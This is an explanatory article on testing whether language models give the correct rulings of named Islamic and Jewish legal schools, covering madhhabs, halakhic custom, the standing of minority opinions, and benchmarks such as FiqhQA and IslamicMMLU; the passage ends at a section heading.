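# Evaluating language-model rulings against named schools of Islamic and Jewish religious law

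## Schools of religious law and what it means to ask a model for one school's ruling

Islam and Judaism each have a body of religious law that covers ordinary life, including prayer, food, marriage and burial. Islamic jurisprudence is called fiqh, and Jewish religious law is called halakha. Neither religion has a single authority who settles the law for every believer. Muslims and Jews follow schools, communities and individual scholars who give different answers to the same question, so a question about "Islamic law" or "Jewish law" often has no single answer until the person asking says whose law they mean. Many people now ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, these questions. A Muslim in Senegal who follows the Maliki school needs the Maliki answer, and a fluent reply that gives the Hanbali one is wrong for that person, even if it is valid Islamic law.

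### Fiqh and its schools

Muslims distinguish the sharia, God's law as conveyed by the Quran and the Prophet Muhammad's example, from fiqh, the rulings that jurists derive from those sources. They regard the sharia as unchanging and fiqh as fallible. Jurists start from the Quran and the hadith (reports of what Muhammad said, did and tacitly approved). Where these leave a question open, they turn to the consensus of earlier scholars, analogy with a settled case, and other methods on which jurists disagree. A madhhab, or school, is a line of jurists who share a method for deriving rulings and the positions it produces. Four Sunni madhhabs took shape in the ninth and tenth centuries, each named after an early jurist, and by the twelfth century almost every Sunni jurist belonged to one.

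| School | Early jurist | Where it predominates | A mark of its method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | Abu Hanifa (c. 699–767) | South and Central Asia | Wide use of analogy; room for the jurist's discretion and for custom |
| Maliki | Malik ibn Anas (c. 711–795) | North and West Africa | Weight on the inherited practice of the people of Medina |
| Shafi'i | al-Shafi'i (767–820) | East Africa and Southeast Asia | No reliance on local tradition as precedent |
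| Hanbali | Ahmad ibn Hanbal (780–855) | North and Central Arabia | Quran and hadith above all; custom and discretion never suffice alone |

The four Sunni schools recognise one another. A Hanafi jurist who thinks a Shafi'i ruling is mistaken will still count it as sound for Shafi'is to follow. Shi'i Muslims have their own schools, including the Zaydi, the Isma'ili and the Ja'fari. The Ja'fari school is followed by the Twelvers, the largest Shi'i branch, and is named after the sixth imam, Ja'far al-Sadiq. On points of law, the Shi'i schools differ from the Sunni schools about as much as the Sunni schools differ among themselves. The Ibadi school, which predominates in Oman, is neither Sunni nor Shi'i. In the Amman Message of 2005, prominent scholars from around the world affirmed that the followers of eight schools are Muslims: the four Sunni schools, the Ja'fari, the Zaydi, the Ibadi and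 the small Zahiri school.

### The funeral prayer for an absent person

When a Muslim dies, the community has a duty to perform a funeral prayer over the body, and once some people have done so, the rest are free of it. The schools disagree about whether to perform this prayer for someone who died elsewhere, though they all accept the hadith used as evidence. In it, Muhammad announced the death of the Negus, the king of Abyssinia, on the day he died. He then led his companions to the prayer ground, lined them up in rows and prayed for the Negus, whose body was across the Red Sea.

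The Prophet performed the funeral prayer for the Negus without the body present, and jurists disagree about whether anyone else may do the same. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) includes the question in FiqhQA, a set of test questions for language models with a separate answer for each Sunni school. The Hanafi and Maliki answers are that the prayer is not prescribed, meaning that the law does not provide for it as a form of worship, because praying for the Negus was a privilege of the Prophet alone. The Shafi'i and Hanbali answers are that it is prescribed, because two authentic hadiths establish it and anyone who claims a special privilege has to bring evidence for one.

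The schools' own jurists confirm this two-against-two split. *The Prayer of the Absent* (1996), an Arabic study of the question, attributes the Hanafi and Maliki refusal to their rule that the body must be present before the worshippers at every funeral prayer. The fatwa website IslamQA collects the classical passages in *Can You Offer The Funeral Prayer in Absentia?*. The Maliki al-Khurshi holds that the prayer for the Negus was particular to the Prophet, while the Shafi'i al-Nawawi and the Hanbali Ibn Qudamah allow the prayer for anyone who died away from home.

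Sources within a school can give different reasons for the same ruling. In *Is the Funeral Prayer On One Who Is Absent (Janazat ul-Ghaib) Valid?*, Azam gives the Hanafi ruling that the prayer is invalid. He uses the Hanafi jurist Ibn al-Humam's explanation of the hadith, that the king's bier rose into the Prophet's sight, so the dead man was not absent. FiqhQA's Hanafi answer gives the same ruling but supports it with a different argument.

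### The scale from obligatory to forbidden

Azam adds that the prayer is permitted in the Hanbali school and recommended in the Shafi'i school, while FiqhQA uses "prescribed" for both. Even the two schools that accept the prayer may therefore not fully agree on its status. Understanding the difference requires knowing the scale on which Muslim jurists classify every human act.

Rabbani's *The Hanafi Madhhab’s Approach to Classifying Legal Rulings* lists the five grades that all the schools share: obligatory, sunna (recommended, after the Prophet's example), permitted, disliked and prohibited. A person who omits an obligatory act deserves punishment, while one who omits a recommended act only forgoes a reward. Most questions that believers ask are about where an act falls on this scale.

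Hanafi jurists divide the scale more finely, according to how certain the evidence is. A duty is fard if a decisive text establishes it, and wajib, a step below, if the text leaves room for doubt. They split prohibition in the same way, into haram (prohibited) and makruh tahriman, which Rabbani translates as "prohibitively disliked". According to IslamQA, most legal theorists treat fard and wajib as synonyms, but the Hanafis, and Ahmad ibn Hanbal in one report, distinguish them.

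IslamOnline's *The Difference between Fard and Wajib* illustrates the practical difference with the witr, a prayer said at night after the five daily ones, which Hanafis class as wajib. Hanafis consider a Muslim who denies that the five daily prayers are a duty an unbeliever, but they consider one who denies that the witr is a duty only disobedient. Outside the Hanafi school, the two terms differ in meaning only for the pilgrimage to Mecca, where a pilgrim who leaves out a wajib act must slaughter an animal in expiation, but the pilgrimage remains valid.

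These distinctions make a model's answers harder to check. Translating the Hanafi "wajib" as "obligatory" loses a grade that Hanafis care about. If a model tells a Hanafi that an act is "disliked", it may mean that the act is nearly forbidden or only that it is better avoided, depending on which Arabic term was translated. The schools also often differ by a step or two on the scale without one approving an act that another rejects. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026), a large multiple-choice test of Islamic knowledge, gives the example of saying the five daily prayers in congregation, which is a communal obligation for Shafi'is, a recommended act for Malikis and an individual obligation for Hanbalis. All of these jurists think it good to go to the mosque, but they differ on what wrong, if any, a man does by staying at home.

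### A school's ruling and a fatwa

A mufti is a scholar qualified to give rulings in Islamic law, and a fatwa is the ruling he gives to a particular questioner. The fatwa draws on the school's general ruling and the questioner's circumstances, and the mufti may need several further steps to get from the general ruling to the fatwa.

During Malaysia's COVID-19 lockdown, someone asked whether he could perform the funeral prayer in absentia for Muslims who died while the mosques were closed. In *Irsyad al-Fatwa Series 484*, the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office first quoted al-Nawawi's statement of the general Shafi'i ruling, that the prayer is allowed when the dead person is in another place, near or far, and that no Shafi'i disputes this. But the questioner might well have been in the same town as the body, so the office also cited a later Shafi'i, Zainuddin al-Malibari, who allowed people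 kept from the funeral by confinement or illness to pray in absentia. It treated the lockdown as a hindrance of that kind. It added that the questioner could instead wait until the lockdown ended and pray at the grave, provided he had been eligible to pray on the day of the death.

A fatwa need not follow one school. In April 2020 the fatwa committee of the Assembly of Muslim Jurists of America (AMJA) answered a similar question, about groups that wanted to offer such prayers every day for the pandemic's dead. *Offering daily funeral prayers in absentia for those who died* (2020) compares three opinions and adopts the one the committee found strongest, that the prayer is for people who had no funeral prayer where they died and for people who had done the religion some great service. Both parts of this ruling come from views attributed to Ahmad ibn Hanbal, but by the committee's own account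 the Hanbali school allows the prayer for every absent Muslim. The ruling is also narrower than the Shafi'i school's and broader than the Hanafi school's. The committee began by saying there is scholarly "agreement" that someone who had no funeral prayer should get one in absentia, but Hanafi and Maliki jurists reject this, and their position is not among the three opinions. Language models learn from web text that includes pages like this one as well as school manuals, so they might well repeat the mistake.

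Atif and colleagues deliberately exclude fatwas from FiqhQA and test only each school's established positions, because a fatwa depends on its context. This makes scoring possible, but a good score covers only the textbook part of a mufti's work. It doesn't cover adapting a ruling to a person's circumstances, which the Malaysian questioner also needed.

### Halakha and its looser kind of school

Halakha starts from the commandments of the Torah and from the Talmud, a record of rabbinic argument whose main version, the Babylonian, took shape around the sixth century. The Talmud often leaves disputes undecided, so later scholars wrote codes that told people which rulings to follow. The most widely accepted code is the Shulchan Aruch, which Joseph Karo finished in Safed in 1563 and published in Venice in 1565. Karo generally followed the practice of Sephardi Jews, whose traditions go back to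 Spain and Portugal. Moses Isserles of Kraków, known as the Rema, added glosses wherever the practice of Ashkenazi Jews, those of central and eastern Europe, differed. Printers put the glosses alongside Karo's text, and Ashkenazi Jews generally follow the glosses.

Karo permits rice at Passover, for example, but Isserles notes in his gloss that Ashkenazi Jews avoid it and should not depart from that custom. The same paragraph therefore contains two rulings, and which one applies depends on the reader's ancestry.

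A posek, a scholar qualified to rule, answers new questions with a ruling called a psak. Written answers are called responsa and have accumulated for more than a thousand years. Codes and commentaries draw on them and differ by community. Many Ashkenazi Jews consult the *Mishnah Berurah*, in which Yisrael Meir Kagan (1838–1933) summarized later opinion on prayer, the Sabbath and the holidays. Sephardi and Mizrahi (Middle Eastern) Jews have the *Yalkut Yosef*, based on the rulings of the Israeli chief rabbi Ovadia Yosef. The Hasidic movement Chabad has a code written by its founder.

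Jewish law is divided by custom, by movement and by individual authority, and none of these divisions is a school in quite the sense that the Maliki school is. Ashkenazi and Sephardi poskim work from the same Talmud by much the same methods, but differ in inherited practice and in whom they defer to. The modern movements disagree about the standing of the law itself. Orthodox Jews hold halakha binding and change it little. The Conservative movement also holds it binding but allows more development, through a law committee of its rabbis. Reform Judaism treats it as a source of guidance and leaves the decision to the individual. Many observant Jews also follow one particular posek. These divisions overlap, so a person can be Orthodox, Sephardi and a follower of Ovadia Yosef. "What do Hanafis say about the absent funeral prayer?" therefore specifies enough to determine an answer, but "What does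 Orthodox halakha say about rice at Passover?" does not, because Ashkenazi and Sephardi customs differ.

Halakhists also weigh duties by their source, somewhat as the Hanafis do. A Torah commandment ranks above a rabbinic enactment, and in cases of doubt the usual rule is to be strict about the first and lenient about the second. An answer that says only "forbidden" omits whether the prohibition comes from the Torah or the rabbis, which a posek would want to know in a hard case.

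### The parts of a test

Testing whether a model can give one school's ruling requires a question, an instruction that names the school, a reference answer (the answer that counts as correct) and a grader who compares the model's answer with the reference. FiqhQA has 120 questions, each in Arabic and English with four reference answers, which makes 960 question-answer pairs. One of the 120 questions is about the absent funeral prayer.

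The question itself is plain: what is the ruling on performing this prayer? In their published prompts for a part of the test in which the model may decline to answer, Atif and colleagues tell it to answer as an Islamic scholar according to the given school. They also tell it to mention disagreement within the school only if there is some, to leave out proofs from the Quran and the Prophet's example, and to reply "I don't know" at the slightest doubt.

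The reference answers come mainly from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, a standard work that sets out the four schools' positions side by side. The team extracted rulings by hand, used GPT-4o to turn them into questions and answers, and had native Arabic speakers check the result. The funeral item shows how much such an answer can leave out. Its wording closely matches a passage by the Saudi scholar al-Bassam that IslamQA quotes, but it omits the middle position and the differing reports from Ahmad ibn Hanbal that al-Bassam gives next.

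Atif and colleagues again used GPT-4o as the grader, a method known as a model judge, and people checked a sample of its marks. The judge receives the reference answer and the model's answer. It marks whether the model's answer is correct given the reference, and rates how close the two are on a scale from 1 (contradictory) to 3 (identical in meaning). Its prompt doesn't include the question, the name of a school or any legal source, so it can assess correctness only against the reference answer. A model that gives the Hanafi ruling with Ibn al-Humam's reason may therefore lose a mark even though it has the law right, because the reference answer contains the other reason.

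Multiple choice avoids that problem. In IslamicMMLU, 820 questions name a school and offer four rulings, and the model replies with a letter. The wrong options are other schools' rulings or plausible variations. Abdelaal and colleagues also argue that marking answers right or wrong is "fundamentally insufficient" for fiqh, because a model that follows one school when the answer key follows another has made no error. That is true when the question names no school, but when it asks for the Shafi'i position, the Maliki one is a mistake, and IslamicMMLU scores it as one. Another 800 questions name no school and have four correct options, one for each school, so the model's choice shows which school it leans to.

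We found no evaluation of this size for halakha. The evidence on the Jewish side comes from case studies and informal trials, in which the standard for a correct answer may be one rabbi's judgement of the model's output.

For either religion, a tester first wants to know whether the model's answer is the school's. A model that tells a Hanafi that the absent funeral prayer is prescribed has not given the Hanafi answer. One such error could come from ignorance or from the many web pages that favour the prayer, so the tester next checks whether the errors lean one way. Over hundreds of questions, the model's wrong answers might be more permissive than the school's, or closer to modern opinion, more often than expected by chance. Both checks require someone who can say what the school's answer is. Abdelaal and colleagues had a professor of comparative jurisprudence at Al-Azhar University in Cairo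 review 213 of their questions, and he rejected three, two of them because they credited a ruling to the wrong school. A scholar who compares the schools can catch that kind of error, but a Maliki mufti is better placed to judge whether Malikis could accept an unusual answer as their own.

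## What counts as a legitimate ruling within a school

A Maliki mufti who checks a model's answer may find that it matches an opinion a Maliki jurist held in the twelfth century, though most of the school has since preferred another. Whether the answer counts as an error depends on that opinion's standing in the school.

An opinion can have one of four standings:

- **Relied-upon:** the school treats the opinion as its standard one for practice.
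- **Accepted minority:** the school prefers another opinion, but lets people follow this one under certain conditions.
- **Recorded but rejected:** the school's books preserve the opinion and its scholars let nobody act on it.
- **Outside the school:** no competent scholar would give the opinion as the school's ruling, though it may be sound law for someone else.

The legitimate range consists of the relied-upon position and the accepted minority opinions. Muslim and Jewish jurists don't use exactly these four labels, so the labels only approximate the jurists' own terms.

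| Standing | Islamic terms | Jewish counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied-upon | mu'tamad, usually also rajih or mashhur | The settled law | Hanafi: the funeral prayer for an absent person is not prescribed |
| Accepted minority | da'if, in the sense of "less strong" | An individual's opinion that is "worthy to rely upon" in need | Shafi'i: touching one's mother breaks ritual purity |
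| Recorded but rejected | da'if, in the sense of "baseless"; shadhdh | An opinion that the Talmud decided against | Rice can become leaven at Passover |
| Outside the school | Another school's position, or nobody's | Another community's custom, or a ruling picked by taste | For a Hanafi: the absent funeral prayer is prescribed |

### The Islamic terms

SeekersGuidance, an online school of traditional Islamic learning, describes the mu'tamad as the position that a school practises and teaches today. It rests on an earlier position that jurists judged better supported, or rajih (preponderant). Mashhur means "well known", and its use varies. The thirteenth-century Shafi'i jurist al-Nawawi used it in his manual *Minhaj al-Talibin* for the stronger of two statements by al-Shafi'i himself when the competing statement is weak. Other Shafi'i texts use it loosely for any position that most of the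 school's scholars hold. The position most scholars hold is probably the mu'tamad, but sometimes it is not.

Each school also has rules for finding its relied-upon position. Later Shafi'is follow al-Rafi'i and al-Nawawi, and prefer al-Nawawi where the two disagree. Ibn Abidin of Damascus (d. 1836) put the Hanafi rule into verse in a manual for muftis, which Brooks quotes in *Some Protocols of Fatwa in Light of Classical Scholarship*. Under this rule, a mufti must follow the "manifest transmission", the best-attested reports of what the school's first masters taught, unless the school's qualified scholars preferred another opinion.

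Da'if means "weak", and it covers opinions of very different quality. SeekersGuidance's *Dealing with differing opinions in Islam* gives as an example the Shafi'i opinion that touching even one's mother or daughter breaks wudu, the state of ritual purity needed for prayer. Shafi'is do not rely on this opinion, but they find it plausible. The article contrasts it with a "maverick" opinion that pilgrims, who must stand on the plain of Arafa, could fulfil this duty on a boulder carried from Arafa to another country. No school relies on that opinion, it fits badly with the law's normal principles, and the advice is to ignore it. Jurists call such an opinion shadhdh, or aberrant.

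According to IslamQA's *Can one follow a minority position or weak opinion?*, Ibn Abidin similarly distinguished opinions that are less strong than the preferred one from opinions that are unsound or baseless. He reported a consensus that nobody may follow the baseless kind. A person may follow a less strong opinion if it suits his circumstances, if it is still valid to follow in the present age, and if he follows it in a sound manner.

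### Need, rank and the mixing of schools

Need is the usual reason for following a weaker opinion. MuslimMatters (2023), an online magazine, quotes three conditions for doing so from *Nashr al-Bunud*, a Maliki work on legal theory. The opinion must not be too weak, its attribution to a mujtahid (a jurist able to derive rulings from the sources himself) must be established, and the person under pressure must be certain of his need. A scholar who sees only the text of an answer cannot tell whether the questioner meets the last condition.

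The needs of a whole community can also affect a ruling. Egypt's official fatwa office, in Dar al-Ifta's *An introduction to the fiqh of Muslim minorities*, holds that the circumstances of Muslims in non-Muslim countries often compel a mufti to rule against his school's established opinion. Ibn Abidin gave local custom similar weight. He required a mufti to know the customs of his own people and place, according to Al-Fijawi's *The importance of considering custom (URF-ADAT) in issuing fatwa (IFTA’)* (2017).

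Muftis sometimes borrow a ruling from another school. IlmGate, a website of traditional Islamic scholarship, describes how later Hanafis adopted the Maliki rule that a buyer tricked into a grossly unfair price may return the goods. Ibn Abidin records this as the ruling on which Hanafi muftis give fatwas. A tester working from an early Hanafi manual would mark a model's answer wrong for following the Maliki rule, even though a practising Hanafi mufti would recognise it.

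A jurist's rank determines how much discretion he has in ruling. A mujtahid follows his own reasoning from the sources, while a muqallid follows a jurist or school without judging the evidence, as nearly all lay Muslims do. Most muftis fall somewhere between the two. In the introduction to his *Majmu'*, al-Nawawi separated the independent mujtahid from muftis who work inside a school, and he graded the school's muftis from those who can extend its method to new cases down to those who know its positions and pass them on. Hallaq, in *Authority, continuity, and change in Islamic law* (2001), points out that such rankings presuppose loyalty to a school and a detailed history of its scholars. The rankings define how far a jurist may move within a body of law he has already accepted. A senior Hanafi might therefore legitimately choose a weak opinion that a junior one could only report. A lay person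 who picks the same opinion from a chatbot's list is still a muqallid, even if the list is good.

Talfiq means combining several schools' rulings in a single act. Suppose a man washes for prayer, then bleeds from a cut and touches his wife. Hanafis hold that the bleeding breaks his purity and the touch does not, and Shafi'is hold the reverse. If he takes the Shafi'i view of the blood and the Hanafi view of the touch, he can conclude that he is still pure, but neither school accepts his prayer. Ibn Abidin uses this case and treats the prayer as void. The Hanafi borrowing about tricked buyers avoids the problem because the whole rule comes from one school. Modern states have combined schools more freely, commonly drawing their legal codes from several.

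The objection to collecting leniencies concerns motive. A person could follow one school at a time, never commit talfiq, and still always choose the most lenient school. The Andalusian Maliki al-Shatibi (d. 1388) argued in his *Muwafaqat* that the law is meant to free people from the rule of their desires, and that someone who shops for easy answers is again ruled by them. Taqi Usmani argues in *The Issue of Taqlid and Adopting a Madhhab* (2012) that early Muslims could ask any scholar within reach because the schools were not yet codified, and nobody feared that they were choosing by convenience. That danger became real once all the opinions were on record. A model that can retrieve the easiest ruling from four schools in a second makes such shopping even easier, though an answer that keeps to the school the person named does not enable it.

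### Why the rabbis kept rejected opinions

Jewish law starts from majority rule, but the Mishnah, the collection of rabbinic law from around 200 CE on which the Talmud comments, gives two opposing reasons for recording minority opinions. *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.5*, from the online Jewish library Sefaria, explains the first, which is that a later court may prefer the individual's opinion and rely on it. Without such an opinion on record, the later court could overturn an earlier court's ruling only if it were greater than that court in both wisdom and number. Rabbi Judah gives the opposite reason in the next paragraph of the Mishnah, according to Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.6*. He says the opinion is preserved so that, when someone cites it as a tradition he received, others can tell him that the sages have already rejected it.

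The Posen Library's *Mishnah Eduyyot* describes the choice as between an open and a closed Mishnah. The sources differ on who held which view. Sperber's *On How to Lean toward Leniency* quotes the Tosefta, a companion collection to the Mishnah, which attributes to Rabbi Judah the view that people may rely on the minority opinion in an hour of need.

The Talmud gives a more generous account of rejected opinions in Eruvin 13b. The schools of Hillel and Shammai argued for three years until a heavenly voice declared that both positions were "the words of the living God" and that the law followed Hillel. A rejected opinion can therefore be true Torah and still not be the law. Sperber takes this as support for his view that rabbis should use minority opinions more freely. But the passage also rules for Hillel and gives a Jew no permission to follow Shammai.

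### Pressing circumstances

The conditions for acting on a minority opinion come from other passages of the Talmud. *כללי הוראה ז. שעת הדחק וחומרות*, Berkovits's set of annotated sources on how to give rulings, begins with a case about Hanukkah lamps. Zoroastrian priests in Persia forbade fires on certain days, and Jews needed to move their lamps out of sight on the Sabbath. The third-century sage Rav agreed with Rabbi Judah, who forbade handling such a lamp for the whole Sabbath, but he let people move their lamps in this case. When his students asked whether this was the law, he answered that Rabbi Simeon, who took the lenient view, was worthy of being relied on in pressing circumstances (*sha'at ha-dechak*).

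Under another passage, Niddah 9b, nobody may rely on an opinion, even in an emergency, if the sages have already decided the law against it. This rule distinguishes an accepted minority opinion from one that is recorded but rejected.

Isserles, whose glosses record Ashkenazi practice, turned these cases into practical rules. The usual rule for doubts, strict on Torah law and lenient on rabbinic law, applies only when the authorities who disagree are of equal standing. A rabbi may not follow a lesser authority against a greater one even in an emergency, unless heavy financial loss is also at stake. In monetary cases, a judge who says he will follow whichever authority he wishes gives a false verdict, unless he is a distinguished scholar who can prove his position. These limits closely parallel Islamic jurists' objection to collecting leniencies.

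Later rabbis disagreed about nearly every term in these rules:

- **Torah prohibitions.** The seventeenth-century commentator known as the Shach confined reliance on a minority in cases of heavy loss to rabbinic prohibitions. Sperber attributes the opposite view to him, but the passage that Berkovits reproduces supports the narrower reading.
- **Heavy loss.** One responsum set the threshold at a sixth of the capital. Another replied that this would excuse a man who lost slightly more than one gold coin out of six and give no relief to a man who lost 99 out of 600, and it left the matter to the rabbi's judgement.
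- **Opinions missing from the Shulchan Aruch.** Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz (1878–1953), known as the Chazon Ish, treated the code's decisions as final, so that no emergency could revive an opinion it omits. Moshe Feinstein (1895–1986), a leading Orthodox authority in America, thought that the code had only weighed one opinion against another and had not closed the question.

Berkovits also cites a responsum in which Judah Minz, an authority of fifteenth-century Italy, holds that a rabbi who permits something because of heavy loss must say so. Otherwise, the questioner will wonder why the same rabbi forbids it at other times. By that standard, an answer that gives the lenient opinion without the condition is defective, even though the opinion is within the range of legitimate rulings.

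### A movement that approves several answers

The Conservative movement has a formal procedure for deciding which rulings are legitimate. According to the Rabbinical Assembly's *Committee on Jewish Law & Standards*, the committee has 25 voting rabbis, and a responsum that wins six votes becomes an official position of the movement. Dissents may be attached but have no official status. Each local rabbi considers the approved positions and decides for their own community.

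A ruling needs only six of the committee's 25 votes, so the committee can approve contradictory rulings. In December 2006 it approved three on homosexuality in one day. Lando's *Conservatives approve gay rulings* reports that Joel Roth's paper kept the ban on ordaining gay rabbis and on same-sex ceremonies, while one by Elliot Dorff, Daniel Nevins and a colleague opened the way to both. Each paper won a majority, so at least one rabbi must have voted for both. JTA's *Backgrounder what the Conservative rulings on homosexuality really mean* adds that a third paper, which called for therapy to change sexual orientation, passed with exactly six votes. Two more permissive papers won seven votes each but failed because the committee had classed them as *takkanot*, legislative changes that need an absolute majority.

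The movement also limits which rulings are legitimate. Tucker explains in *Defense of the CJLS* that the committee can propose a Standard of Rabbinic Practice, which binds every member of the Rabbinical Assembly once the Assembly's convention enacts it. Stein traces the history of one such standard, the prohibition on interfaith marriage. If a model says that a Conservative rabbi may officiate at an interfaith wedding, its answer falls outside the movement's legitimate rulings, unlike either side's answer on ordination after 2006.

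### Legumes at Passover

At Passover, Jews may not eat chametz, or leaven. Ashkenazi Jews also traditionally avoid *kitniyot*, a category that includes rice, beans, lentils and corn. Karo permits kitniyot, which is the basic Sephardi position, and Isserles's gloss forbids them, which is the basic Ashkenazi one. The history behind these positions includes an example of nearly every standing a ruling can have.

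The Mishnah names five grains that can become matzah, and the Talmud concludes that only these can become leaven. One sage, Rabbi Yohanan ben Nuri, counted rice as a grain and held that eating it leavened carried the Torah's penalty for chametz. This minority opinion is the strictest in the debate. *Rice, beans and kitniyot on Pesah* (Golinkin, 2015) recounts that the Talmud rejects it, reporting that nobody pays attention to it.

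Early Ashkenazi authorities permitted legumes on Passover. A collection of texts on Sefaria quotes Rashi (1040–1105), the French commentator, as allowing people to cook all of them. Golinkin, a Conservative scholar, and the Orthodox Yeshivat Har Etzion both date the custom of avoiding them to thirteenth-century France and Provence. The first writers to mention the custom did not know the reason for it. Golinkin counts at least twelve explanations, including that wheat gets mixed into the beans and that people might confuse bean porridge with grain porridge. One medieval rabbi called the custom mistaken, and another called it foolish.

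The Ashkenazi custom of not eating legumes (kitniyot) on Passover has survived criticism from within the tradition. In the eighteenth century Jacob Emden, an eminent German rabbi, offered to support anyone who would abolish it, because poor families went hungry and overworked bakers made matzah carelessly. Tzvi Hirsch Chajes answered in 1849 that a custom so widespread had the force of Torah law, and that only a court greater than its originators could repeal it. He also described a famine in which one sage permitted legumes and the leading rabbis opposed him. Levin and Reisner (2015) recount this history in *A Teshuvah Permitting Ashkenazim to Eat Kitniyot on Pesah* and side with Emden.

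Levin and Reisner's responsum passed the Conservative committee on 24 December 2015 by 19 votes to one, with two abstentions. It permits Ashkenazim to eat kitniyot under conditions such as sorting dried beans and rice before the holiday and buying canned beans only with Passover certification. On the same day the committee approved Golinkin's separate responsum, which also permits kitniyot, by 15 votes to three, with four abstentions. Levin and Reisner voted against it.

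Five rabbis then argued in *Dissenting opinion* (Berkowitz, Peltz and colleagues, 2016) that the custom remains in force, though vegetarians and vegans may eat kitniyot if their health requires it. One of the five, Baruch Frydman-Kohl, had voted for Levin and Reisner's permission (The CJN, *Canadians weigh in on Conservative movement’s ruling in favour of kitniyot*). Levin told Holzel, of the *Jewish Ledger*, that the ruling did not instruct anyone to abandon the custom and only gave a basis for doing so to those who chose to.

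Sephardi practice also varies. According to Peninei Halakha's *The Practice of Prohibiting Kitniyot*, most Sephardi communities eat rice and legumes on Passover, but some leading Sephardi authorities reported that many pious Jews avoid rice because someone once found wheat in rice that had already been checked.

| Named school | "You may eat rice and beans" | "Avoid them, by custom" | "Rice can become leaven" |
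|---|---|---|---|
| Orthodox, Ashkenazi | Recorded but rejected; leniency in a famine is disputed | Relied-upon | Recorded but rejected |
| Orthodox, Sephardi | Relied-upon | A pious stringency for rice; outside the school for beans | Recorded but rejected |
| Conservative, of Ashkenazi descent | Approved twice in 2015 | Defended in a dissent; a local rabbi may still require it | Recorded but rejected |

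The question "May I eat rice at Passover?" has two defensible answers for a Conservative Jew of Ashkenazi descent, while inherited custom determines the answer for most Orthodox Jews. A model that tells an Orthodox Ashkenazi Jew that the rabbis now permit rice is reporting a real Conservative ruling that does not apply to the person asking.

### Lenient, minority and reformist opinions

Lenient, minority and reformist opinions are distinct, though people often speak of them as if they were the same. A lenient opinion permits more, or demands less, than the position it is compared with. A minority opinion is one the school does not prefer. A reformist opinion revises the school's established position by appealing to modern values or by reading the sources outside the school's method. Abraham (2014), in *On Leniency and Stringency*, likewise calls leniency and change in Jewish law related but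 "certainly not identical".

Leniency, minority status and reform are separate properties of a ruling. A Sephardi who eats rice on Passover is lenient by Ashkenazi standards, but he is following his own school's standard position, not reforming it. Rabbi Yohanan ben Nuri's opinion about rice is a minority one and is stricter than the law, as is the Shafi'i opinion about touching one's mother. Some Jews seek out strict minority opinions. *Mesillat Yesharim*, an eighteenth-century guide to piety that Berkovits quotes, advises the pious to heed a lone strict opinion if its reasoning seems sound. Rabbi Simeon's view of the Hanukkah lamp was a lenient minority opinion but not a modern one.

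Levin and Reisner's ruling is lenient and at least partly reformist. They argue from Talmudic precedent, but also from the cost of Passover food, healthier eating and a wish for "an accessible Judaism unencumbered by unneeded prohibitions". The ruling won 19 of the committee's 22 votes. Golinkin permits the same foods and also mentions prices and family unity, but most of his case rests on the Talmud, more than fifty medieval authorities and earlier rabbis' readiness to drop mistaken customs. A grader who saw only "rice is permitted" could not tell which argument was used to support it.

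Change can also make the law stricter. Levin and Reisner's examples include the medieval ban on polygamy attributed to Rabbenu Gershom and the modern campaign against smoking, whose opponents pointed out that great and pious teachers had smoked. A test that measures change by counting permissive answers will therefore miss strict reforms and count old leniencies as new.

### Whether every school has a determinate range

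Testing would be easier if every school had a clearly defined range of legitimate rulings, so that a learned member could say whether any answer to any question fell within it. This requires recognised authorities who agree on which opinions are admissible, even when they prefer different ones. Their agreement must also last long enough and be widespread enough for someone to record it.

The range of legitimate rulings within a school changes over time. Rashi's permission to cook legumes on Passover was ordinary Ashkenazi law in the eleventh century, but an Orthodox Ashkenazi rabbi could not give it as a general rule today. Specifying a date solves this, because the law on this point was definite in 1090 and is definite in 2026. However, people who ask a model about "Ashkenazi law" seldom give a date, and a model trained on texts from every century may answer with the law of the wrong century.

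Legitimate rulings within a school can also differ by place. Golinkin first published his permission in Israel in 1989, and Chevrei Tzedek's *The Kitnityot Dilemma Redux*, a synagogue's discussion of the question, describes it as a ruling "made in Israel for Israel". For a quarter of a century, the answer for a Conservative Ashkenazi could depend on the country. Hanafi rulings can vary in the same way, because Ibn Abidin requires a mufti to know local custom. One can again narrow the description, to Conservative Jews in North America or Hanafis in Damascus. But with enough narrowing, the "school" becomes one rabbi and his congregation, and the claim is then about individuals.

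Disagreement among a school's members is harder to answer, because they may dispute what makes a ruling legitimate as well as the ruling itself. Roth resigned from the Conservative committee after the 2006 vote and wrote that the permissive ruling was "really outside the halachic framework". Roth, a professor of Talmud, knew the movement's procedure well, and the ruling was official under it, but he denied that a vote could make a ruling halakhic. The Chazon Ish and Feinstein similarly disagreed over whether an opinion missing from the Shulchan Aruch could ever be revived, and Orthodoxy has no committee to decide between them by vote.

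Such disputes concern borderline cases and leave much of a school's range of legitimate rulings determinate. No Orthodox authority teaches that rice is chametz, and the ordinary Orthodox Ashkenazi rule against eating rice is not in doubt. But there can be many borderline cases. Yeshiva.co, an Orthodox site, explains that mustard is not really kitniyot but that Ashkenazim avoid it because it grows in pods. Feinstein held that peanuts fall outside the custom, while Golinkin lists them among the foods that people came to forbid. Berkowitz and colleagues list sunflower seeds among the foods the custom now covers, then approve sunflower oil in the same short document on the ground that it is not kitniyot.

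The claim is therefore too strong, but a weaker version holds. For a school at a stated time and place, many answers are clearly legitimate, many are clearly not, and competent members disagree about the rest. The range of disagreement is narrow for the Hanafi ruling on the absent funeral prayer and wide for peanuts at Passover. A benchmark that records one position per school can check whether a model gives the relied-upon answer. To measure the range of disagreement, a tester has to ask several scholars of the same school about the same answer and record where they disagree.

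## Tests that name a school of Islamic law

Three benchmarks and one smaller study have tested language models on the law of named Islamic schools. Each benchmark marks answers against the one position its builders recorded for each question. Scores depend heavily on how the questions are asked and marked. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a fully correct answer to 28% of the Arabic questions in FiqhQA but picked the right option for 78.5% of the fiqh questions in IslamicMMLU, which are also in Arabic.

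### Writing out a ruling

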